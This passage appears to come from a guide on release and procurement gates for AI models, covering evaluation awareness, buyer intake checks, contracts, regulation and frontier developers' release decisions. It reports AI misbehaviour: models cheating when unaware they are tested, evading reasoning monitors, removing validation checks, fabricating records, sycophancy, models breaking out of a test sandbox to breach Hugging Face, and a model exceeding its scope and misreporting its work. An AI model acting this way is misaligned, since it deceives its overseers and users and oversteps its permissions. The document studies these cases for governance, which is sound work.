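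An informal experiment on Anthropic's models gives more support to the usual worry. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may also fit with the OpenAI study, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured.

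Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other test environments. But some of its solutions used different numbers from those it claimed, and in a separate programming task it exploited weaknesses in the scoring. An approver who saw only the low cheating rate would have thought the model more honest than it was.

Researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises a test without writing that down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A model that mentions being tested less often may therefore still recognise tests as often as before.

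A developer can look for the problem directly by running a test with the correct objective stated, with a wrong one stated and with none, and distrusting the score if the three results differ widely. It can also compare test results with monitored use by its own staff, who give the model real work before customers do. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap between tests and real use. Audits that search more freely for failures can also help. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which get a lot of computing power, found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records without telling the user.

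### Evidence about data, access and process

Behavioural tests are still the main way to find an accidental flaw, and a failed test gives the approver a good reason to stop. But an approver who wants more assurance than one clean test provides will often learn more from a different kind of evidence than from a second test of the same kind.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four defences: securing the computers used to develop and run the model, auditing its training data, auditing the model itself, and monitoring it in use so that people or software can block harmful actions. Each defence can catch problems that the others miss. An attacker who chooses a trigger that no test contains still has to get poisoned data past a filter or change files without leaving a trace in the access logs. A clean dataset does not rule out a later swap of the weights, and perfect access logs would not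 show that a model had accidentally learned to write bad code. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four defences underdeveloped, so someone must still accept some risk even when all four are used.

Good records of data and access would lower the starting probability in the earlier calculation. If they lowered it from 1% to 0.2%, one clean test would leave about 0.08%, less than half of what two independent tests leave when starting from 1%. The 0.2% does not come from an experiment. An approver has to judge how much the records should lower the starting probability, and a log that an administrator can edit should lower it very little.

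OpenAI has begun to apply a similar mixture of evidence to its own models. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes an assessment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, of whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions. Apollo will examine four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
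- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A behavioural test is most directly relevant to the second claim. For the others, Apollo needs material such as training data, records of internal use and the monitoring systems themselves.

In the invented example, Alder's approver holds the wider trial for the second audit and uses the two weeks to check how the data reached the model. The register has a clean scan of the fine-tuning dataset, but the scan's hash does not match the one in the training log. The access log shows that an engineer added 212 examples after the scan. Osei finds that they are corrections to mislabelled code, scans them in an afternoon and finds nothing suspicious. The approver adds a blocking condition that the next training run cannot start unless the two hashes match.

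## How should a buyer of a model run its own gate?

In the invented example, Alder's approver settled a doubt about Alder-2 by reading an access log and having a colleague scan 212 training examples. The bank that may buy the assistant can do neither, so, like most buyers, it has to rely on the evidence the seller will share, the tests it can run itself and the limits it can put on the model's use.

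A buyer's decision is also narrower than the seller's. Alder has to judge whether Alder-2 is safe enough for all its customers, while the bank has to judge whether the model suits particular jobs there. A model that is good enough to write a staff canteen website may be a poor choice for writing code that moves money, so the seller's approval can't replace the buyer's.

### Four kinds of buyer

A company that uses a *hosted* model sends requests to the producer's servers and gets answers back. It never holds the weights, and the producer can change them without the company noticing. The company controls only what it sends and what it does with the answers.

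A company that fine-tunes a model knows what it added but still has to retest the result. Some producers fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's data and keep the weights, so the customer has to test a new model that it cannot inspect.

A company that downloads open weights can scan the files, examine the weights and keep the same version for as long as it likes. But it has to supply its own filters and monitoring, and it may never hear about faults that others find later.

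A company that buys a product with a model inside may not know which model it is, and the seller may not know much about it either. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a firm building a product on someone else's model may depend on that model's provider for news of changes and security incidents.

In the table, "check" means the buyer can find out for itself, "ask" means the seller may have a record to share, and "trust" means the buyer usually has only the seller's word.

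| Evidence | Hosted model | Fine-tuned model | Downloaded weights | Product with a model inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which version is running | Ask | Check if the buyer holds the weights, otherwise ask | Check | Ask, though the seller may not know |
| Whether anyone has altered the files | Trust | Check if the buyer holds the weights, otherwise trust | Check, if the producer published hashes or signatures | Trust |
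| Behaviour on the buyer's own tasks | Check | Check, before and after fine-tuning | Check | Check, but only through the product |
| Where the training data came from | Ask | Check the buyer's own data, ask about the rest | Ask, or read what the producer published | Usually trust |
| The producer's test results | Ask | Ask, then retest | Read what the producer published, then retest | Ask the seller, who may have to ask the producer |
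| How the filters work | Check their effects | Check their effects | Check, because the buyer sets them up | Check their effects |

Alder makes both the assistant the bank would be buying and the model inside it, so the bank has only one company to ask.

### The intake gate, step by step

In task PW.4.4 of NIST's profile for AI, Booth and colleagues recommend that an organisation verify a model's integrity, provenance and security before using it, and scan and test it for vulnerabilities and malicious content. A buyer can turn these recommendations into a gate with seven steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

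The buyer first identifies the exact model and its origin. A buyer of a hosted model should ask for a version identifier, because a product name is not enough. A buyer who downloads a model should start from the producer's own page and note which earlier models it descends from. Third parties often publish compressed copies that run on smaller machines. Such a copy is a different model, and its hash will not match the producer's.

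Next, the buyer checks that the producer signed the files and that their hashes match. A customer of a hosted model cannot do this and should record in its register that it is relying on the seller.

Engineers should also scan downloaded files for malicious code. Some older weight formats, such as Python's pickle, can run a program as soon as someone opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors are designed to hold only numbers and descriptions of them. But a model often comes with ordinary program code as well, so engineers should first open the files on an isolated machine that holds nothing sensitive, whatever format the weights are in.

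The buyer then tests the model on its own tasks, preferably ones it has never published, against pass marks it set beforehand. It should also measure how well its staff do the same tasks without the model, because a model that makes a mistake in 8% of cases could be better or worse than they are.

Buyers have one advantage over producers in these tests, because they know what an attacker might use to target them. A bank can run each task twice, once with its real name and file names and once with invented ones. If the model does noticeably worse with the real names, the bank should stop and investigate. Similar results are only mildly reassuring, since an attacker could have chosen a different trigger.

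Tests will miss some faults, so the next step is to limit the model's permissions. A coding assistant may need to read one project, but it rarely needs to read all of them, and it doesn't need the passwords to live systems. This may be the most valuable step for a small buyer, because it costs little and needs no evidence from the seller.

Someone inside the company also has to own the model's use. The owner receives the seller's notices, decides when a change calls for new tests and can switch the model off without approval from the department that uses it. If the company has not named an owner, the seller's warnings may go to whoever signed the contract, who might work in purchasing and not know how to act on them.

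The last step is an exit plan that covers what will replace the model, how long the switch will take, how the company will get its settings and records back, and how the seller will delete its copies of the company's data. The company should test the plan before launch, while its staff can still work without the product.

### Dividing the controls

The buyer and seller need to agree which controls each will be responsible for. The Cloud Security Alliance has a matrix of AI controls in 18 domains, with separate advice for each party in the supply chain. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers the producer's part, and its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) covers the buyer's.

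The audit domain shows how the division works. The producer hires independent assessors at least once a year and after significant changes. The customer obtains the report, looks for gaps that matter to its own use and raises them with the producer. When assessors find a fault, the producer fixes it, tests the fix and keeps a record linking the fix to the fault. The customer tracks the critical findings and verifies that each fix deals with the risk in its own systems, which is easy to neglect. For example, a producer might repair a malware filter only for English requests and close the finding, which would do little for a customer whose staff write in Portuguese.

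The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends that customers document who is responsible for audits across the supply chain, including the provider's own suppliers, and define where the provider's controls end and the customer's begin. That would have helped with the networks that Irregular ran for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, where outsiders could not tell who was supposed to close the connection.

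Most of the buyer's audit tasks consist of reading documents supplied by the seller. An annual report can also describe a model that the seller has since replaced. The Cloud Security Alliance advises producers to keep evidence traceable between model versions, training data and deployed systems, so a buyer can reasonably ask which version a report covers.

### Contract terms

A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests that banks consider an addendum on AI that covers approved uses, training on customer data, the seller's own AI suppliers, changes to the model, incidents, audits and liability. A gate depends most on the terms below. The time periods are suggestions, and the last column gives a substitute if the seller refuses a term.

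| Term | What to ask for | If the seller refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Current register entries for the product, with dates and versions | A summary that an outside auditor has checked |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a change to the model, prompt, filters or tools | Daily automatic tests that may reveal a change |
| Incident notice | A report within 72 hours of discovery, then regular updates | Less sensitive data in the product |
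| Audit rights | A visit by the buyer's auditor each year and after a serious incident | One independent report for all customers |
| Version pinning | The right to stay on a tested version for six months after a new one appears | Early access to the new version for testing |
| Rollback | A return to the previous version within a day if the new one fails the buyer's tests | A second product, already tested |
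| Exit | Export of settings and logs, then written confirmation of deletion | A local copy of everything the buyer needs to keep |

Sellers usually offer notice of "material" changes and then decide which changes are material, so the contract should list the changes that require notice. The list should include new features, because a vendor could add AI to an old product without the bank noticing the new risks, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) notes.

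A customer that pins its model to an old version keeps that version's faults along with its tested behaviour. If researchers publish a new way past a filter, the seller may have to tighten the filter for everyone that day. The contract should allow this and require the seller to explain the change within a day or two, so that the customer can rerun its own tests.

Audit rights are the hardest contract term for a buyer to get. A seller with 5,000 business customers cannot host an audit team from each, and every visit would show its defences to more people. A single independent report is a fair substitute if customers have some say in what the auditor examines.

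### What the US government asks for

The US government has more bargaining power than most buyers, so its terms are a useful comparison. On 28 September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges much of the government's buying, issued a contract clause for large language models (LLMs). According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause applies only if an LLM is a material feature of the purchase and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. It does not cover a contractor's use of AI in its own back office.

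MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them, then send daily updates until they resolve them. They may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it, and they must delete the data when the contract ends. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request.

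The government may run its own automated tests for safety, bias and truthfulness, and may suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. Legal 500 explains that contractors must meet the requirements even when they do not control the underlying model, so they will need matching promises from the model's provider.

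GSA also relaxed its terms. In June, after criticism from industry, it dropped the March draft's ban on AI components from outside the United States. FedScoop reports that the final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and, after a termination for cause, caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. A model that works in several steps must provide a summary of the steps it records, but the contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

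Contractors do not have to pass down the rules on foreign control for a fully open model, one whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and data. This exemption does not cover a model whose developer publishes only the weights. The distinction matches what a buyer can check, because the weights alone do not show what went into the training.

The clause is a GSA policy for now, and the agency plans a formal rule after further public comment. It does not apply to software in which AI is incidental. For software in general, federal agencies have set their own assurance requirements since OMB withdrew the standard attestation form. Private buyers can still use similar terms in their own contracts. A seller that reports incidents to the government within 72 hours already has the staff and procedures, so it will find it harder to claim that it cannot do the same for a bank.

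### What bank regulators ask for

Banks have long used mathematical models to judge loans, and from 2011 their main guidance in the United States was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The regulators describe "effective challenge" as the examination of a model by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get it changed. They acknowledge that a vendor may not hand over its code, data or methods, but sound practice is still to learn how the vendor designed the model and what data it used, to validate the product, and to keep checking its results against real outcomes. A bank that urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

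However, the regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore does not cover a coding assistant such as Alder-2, although it does cover a credit-scoring model that the assistant helps to write. It is also aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise banks just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe or unsound practices.

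*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced plans to ask banks how they use AI. The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework to help its examiners assess generative AI and agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence".

The OCC ranks uses by their consequences and the system's autonomy. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers. Tier 4, the lowest risk, is for uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) repeats the OCC's example that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier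 than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether vendors must warn them of material changes, and whether they have enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a vendor's system. The OCC also cautions that a reviewer who merely clicks a button may not provide meaningful oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough when a third party can modify it.

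The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But examiners were asking about these subjects well before November. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* cited unnamed sources who said examiners were asking about AI vendors, their subcontractors, "kill switches" and plans for failures. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could audit the decisions of AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

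A bank that buys a coding assistant therefore has no official pass mark to meet, and should expect to explain how it chose its own. It could answer most of these questions with a dated gate decision and the evidence attached.

### Why a buyer needs a fallback

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models released three days earlier. One of them, Claude Fable 5, was on general sale. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was switching off both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Customers had done nothing wrong, and a contract promising 30 days' notice would not have helped them, because Anthropic had no notice itself.

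The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The restrictions had followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new safety filter in response. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

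A company that had tested Fable 5 for programming in early June therefore got back a different release bundle under the same name. Some of its requests would now go to another model. Although the weights may not have changed, the company needed to repeat its tests to check whether the old results still held.

How soon customers regained access also depended on where they had bought the model. Access returned first on Anthropic's own platforms, and the company said it would restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as quickly as possible. A bank that buys through a cloud company should ask what happens when the producer and the cloud company restore a service at different times.

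The easiest fallback was another Anthropic model, since the order did not cover the others. A customer could have switched within hours if it had already tested one on its own tasks. But a fallback from the same company would not help if that company's servers failed or it went out of business. A second supplier reduces this risk but does not remove it. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. An older model from a second supplier would have been a safer choice than its newest one.

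Downloaded weights would have kept running, since no producer can switch them off remotely, though a government could still forbid their use. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies' customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A bank that can show which of its staff an order covers may be able to keep the model available to the rest.

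How much a buyer should spend on a fallback depends on how long the work can continue without the model. Programmers can write code without an assistant for three weeks, but if a bank's fraud-checking model were suspended, the bank would need a replacement ready the same evening.

### What small buyers can get

A credit union with 40 employees can usually get a large AI company's published system card, a standard security report and a version name. It will not persuade the company to accept its auditors or rewrite its contract, but it can choose a product whose ordinary terms already include version pinning and a ban on training on customer data.

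The credit union can also test the model on 50 tasks from its daily work, which might take two people a couple of days. Even if the model makes no serious mistakes on those tasks, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 6%, so the credit union should have a person check any answer that could cost a customer money. A small buyer should restrict the model's permissions more tightly than a large one, because it has less evidence to justify loosening them.

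Small banks can draw on a US Treasury report on AI when deciding what to ask a seller. The report includes several pages on managing outside AI suppliers, with questions for banks to ask them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Department AI chief encourages bank feedback on the technology* (2024).

Buyers can also pool their efforts. In November 2026, ABA Banking Journal reported that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also regulates banks, and the Conference of State Bank Supervisors had endorsed a new nonprofit. It will develop voluntary standards for products and services that banks buy, and ways to assess whether suppliers meet them. If it covers AI products and suppliers take part, a small bank could rely on a shared assessment that it could not afford alone. The problem extends beyond AI. In its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement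 with Core Service Providers*, the OCC asked how difficulties with essential suppliers affect small banks' ability to compete.

### The bank's decision on Alder-2

In the invented example, Alder's second audit has found no hidden behaviour, and the company offers the assistant to the bank. The bank has 600 programmers, of whom 80 work on payment systems. It sends Alder a list of the evidence it wants.

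| Evidence the bank wants | Alder's answer | What the bank can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version | Sends the bundle's hash with each answer | Take the hash on trust, and run daily tests |
| Tests with hidden instructions | Shares them: no changed files in 400 cases, but 19 harmful suggestions | Review suggestions before accepting them |
| How often programmers accept bad suggestions | Shares the trial result: 9 of 150 planted ones | Add a second reviewer for sensitive code |
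| Test of password checks | Shares a new test of the live bundle: 470 of 500 secure | Repeat it with the bank's own code |
| Full transcripts of both audits | Refuses, because they would reveal secret test questions | Ask for an outside auditor to read them |
| Names of data suppliers | Refuses, and states that every batch has a known source | Ask the auditor to check the records |
| Who can edit the live system prompt | Refuses, because the list would help an attacker | Ask the auditor to confirm that every edit needs two people |

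Each refusal is reasonable, but a careless company could give the same reasons, so the bank learns little from them. For each refusal, the bank's approver asks whether the bank's own tests, an outside auditor or tighter limits could make up for the missing evidence. If nothing can, someone has to accept the risk in writing or the bank has to do without the product.

The bank's engineers collect 200 tasks that involve login and password code. The assistant writes secure code in 171 of them, or about 86%, compared with 94% in Alder's test. Most of the failures involve an old login library that the bank wrote itself and that was probably not in Alder-2's training data. Programmers working without the assistant write secure code in 180, but with only 200 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. When the engineers replace the bank's name and file names with invented ones, the assistant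 writes secure code in 173, so they have found no sign of a trigger aimed at the bank.

The bank's product lead wants every team to use the assistant because it seems about as good as the staff. The approver disagrees about the payment teams. Reviewers would probably catch an ordinary mistake in payment code, but a deliberate weakness could cost the bank millions, and Alder has withheld the evidence that bears on deliberate weaknesses. He gives the other 520 programmers six months' approval to use the version that the bank tested. The payment teams must wait until an auditor has read the transcripts, the data records and the rules for prompt edits. Alder agrees to admit an auditor, and two other customers share the fee.

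The contract then names the people responsible for each control. Reviewing the suggested code is the bank's job alone.

| Control | At Alder | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Malware filter | J. Marsh keeps it working and reports failures | H. Moreau reports misuse by the bank's staff |
| Changes to the bundle | D. Weiss gives 30 days' notice | H. Moreau has the tests repeated before the switch |
| Access to files | K. Brandt keeps the writing tool out of the product | C. Lund blocks payment code, passwords and customer data |
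| Logs | J. Marsh keeps requests for 30 days to detect misuse | C. Lund keeps a copy for a year |
| Review of suggested code | Nobody | A. Rossi requires a second reviewer for login code |
| Switching off | D. Weiss can withdraw the product | H. Moreau can block it at any hour |

Before the launch, Moreau tests the exit plan with a small pilot group by blocking the assistant for a day without warning. Most of the programmers carry on as before. One team cannot release anything, because it has already built the assistant into its automatic checks. Moreau has the team restore its old checks and keep them running alongside the new ones.

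## How have release decisions at frontier developers gone in practice?

The invented bank could ask Alder about its tests but had no way to know how Alder's approver would act if a rival were about to launch first. There is now some evidence of how real developers behave under that pressure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and OpenAI and Anthropic have explained several of the decisions they made in 2025 and 2026.

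### Who decides at the three companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of who does what. Staff test models for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They put the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model has reached a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

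OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads the reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest other conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so some of them would probably notice if leadership launched a model against the group's advice.

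OpenAI sets two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Version 2, from April 2025, still appears to be the latest public version. In May 2026 the company added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it presents as an explanation of how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The second document's risk tiers include harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category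 in the older framework.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) describes two new kinds of document in its overview of the policy: roadmaps that set safety goals, and Risk Reports that quantify the combined risk from all its deployed models. These reports can reveal risks that add up across products, which a review of one model at a time might miss. The overview does not name the person who approves a release. Under version 2 of the policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to approve releases.

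Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. It also approves Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the tests in detail but says very little about who acts on the results. Staff compare each new frontier model with a set of capability levels. If it reaches one, they add safeguards and assess the residual risk, and at the more serious levels they also write a safety case. The model can go ahead once "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. Google DeepMind does not say who makes this decision or whether they also run the product. The governance section is a single paragraph, and frontierrisk calls it "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

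| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.3 (May 2026) | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main reports | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report | Risk Reports on all deployed models | Residual risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | Not named in the overview; under version 2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |
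| Who can step in | The board can reverse a decision | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review | Not specified |
| How rivals affect the rules | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones | Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead | Staff may count rivals' weaker safeguards when they judge the added risk |

All three companies leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but gives no figure for the remaining risk it would accept. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the framework's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards hardly mention how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work. Google DeepMind acknowledges that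 its assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, because the report no longer depends on a close judgement about the threshold.

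### What a rival's release can change

Under its own rules, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

Suppose, in the invented example, that Alder requires its filter to refuse 98% of malware requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that refuses only 60%. Under a rule like OpenAI's, Alder could lower its pass mark to 61%. This has some logic, since an attacker whom Alder's filter stops can use the rival's model instead. But the rival might repair its filter a month later, and Alder would have no deadline under the rule for restoring the old mark. An approver should treat the change as an exception with an expiry date.

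Google DeepMind treats what other developers have done as one factor among several. If another company's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's staff may conclude that releasing their own model adds little risk. They do not have to announce that they relied on this argument. The company also argues that some safeguards do much less good for society unless all the relevant developers adopt them. This is probably true of protecting model weights, because a thief needs only one poorly guarded copy of a dangerous model. But if every developer waits for the others to adopt a safeguard, none of them will adopt it.

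### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, ten days after the date on version 2 of its framework, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Excessive agreeableness was not one of the framework's tracked categories, so the framework did not stop the update. The decision fell to OpenAI's ordinary product review, which the company described in an account published on 2 May 2025. The automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy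 in its release process. It released the update on the basis of the good test results despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

The metrics were a poor guide to sycophancy because people tend to like flattery, at least for a while, and may rate a sycophantic model's answers highly. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had also weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The training and the A/B test could therefore both reward flattery, and only the testers were judging something other than whether users liked the answers.

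OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's impression rather than a score.
- Someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch.
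- Some users can volunteer to try a model before its general release.
- OpenAI will test for sycophancy and announce even small updates, along with their known limits.

The first change matters most because it lets an approver act on a concern before anyone has designed a test for it. A rule for what happens next would make it stronger. For example, any two expert testers could trigger a one-week hold while someone designs a test for their concern.

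### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In the misconfigured tests at Irregular, by contrast, the internet connection was already open. A better gate before launch would not have prevented the OpenAI incident, the company's most serious of 2026, because the models did the damage during testing, before anyone had to decide on a release.

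OpenAI's framework partly anticipated this. It covers important agents that only staff use, and OpenAI can choose to assess a model partway through development if it expects severe risks. At the High level for cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misaligned models before "large-scale internal deployment". But it is unclear whether a test counts as a deployment, and the Critical level is the only one at which every model needs safeguards against severe harm throughout development. Staff could therefore follow these rules and run a security test without having to pass a gate.

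In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If the monitoring ran on the same computers as training, a 50-day run would take about 60 days, which would be a substantial handicap if a rival did not do the same.

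By November, OpenAI had extended its reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Researchers must keep models in sandboxes (computing environments sealed off from other systems), and the company tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely when staff start using a model.

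### GPT-6 Astra: approval with limits

In the same summer, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level for Astra, a model still in development, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

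In between, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. But in its framework, it had committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, yet it was still rewriting the framework two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical.

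OpenAI may have had an internal standard for Critical models by then, but version 2 does not contain one. The public therefore had nothing written in advance to compare Astra's safeguards with.

In September, OpenAI released Astra widely but restricted its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also flag legitimate work. Its *Safety overview* adds that the company strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions, isolated its internal work on Astra more strictly and encrypted checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training.

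Restricting the strongest features to some security specialists lets those specialists find flaws before criminals do. But OpenAI describes the widely released model as having reached the Critical level, so the restriction depends on safeguards that users will try to get past. The framework requires OpenAI to review those safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

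### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

Less than a month later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Jain said it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in both respects. It sometimes continued without asking permission, turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done.

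Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning a model's tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. A team that looked only at completed tasks might therefore have seen an improvement, much as the A/B test had favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

This time OpenAI listened to the researchers who, according to the Journal, had raised the concerns during internal testing. But GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse on alignment tests, while the GPT-4o testers had only a feeling that something was wrong. The 2026 decision shows that OpenAI will stop a release over measured misbehaviour. It is still unknown whether it would now stop one because of a tester's impression.

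OpenAI also gave up less by this decision than it might appear. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for future releases. Sam Altman, its chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. This makes the decision weaker evidence of restraint, because customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work, and a company unconcerned about severe risks might also have held the model back.

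Jain also did not say in the statement how often a model may exceed its scope and still pass. If OpenAI published that limit and how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope, outsiders could check whether the next model meets the same standard or a lower one.

### Safety cases before training

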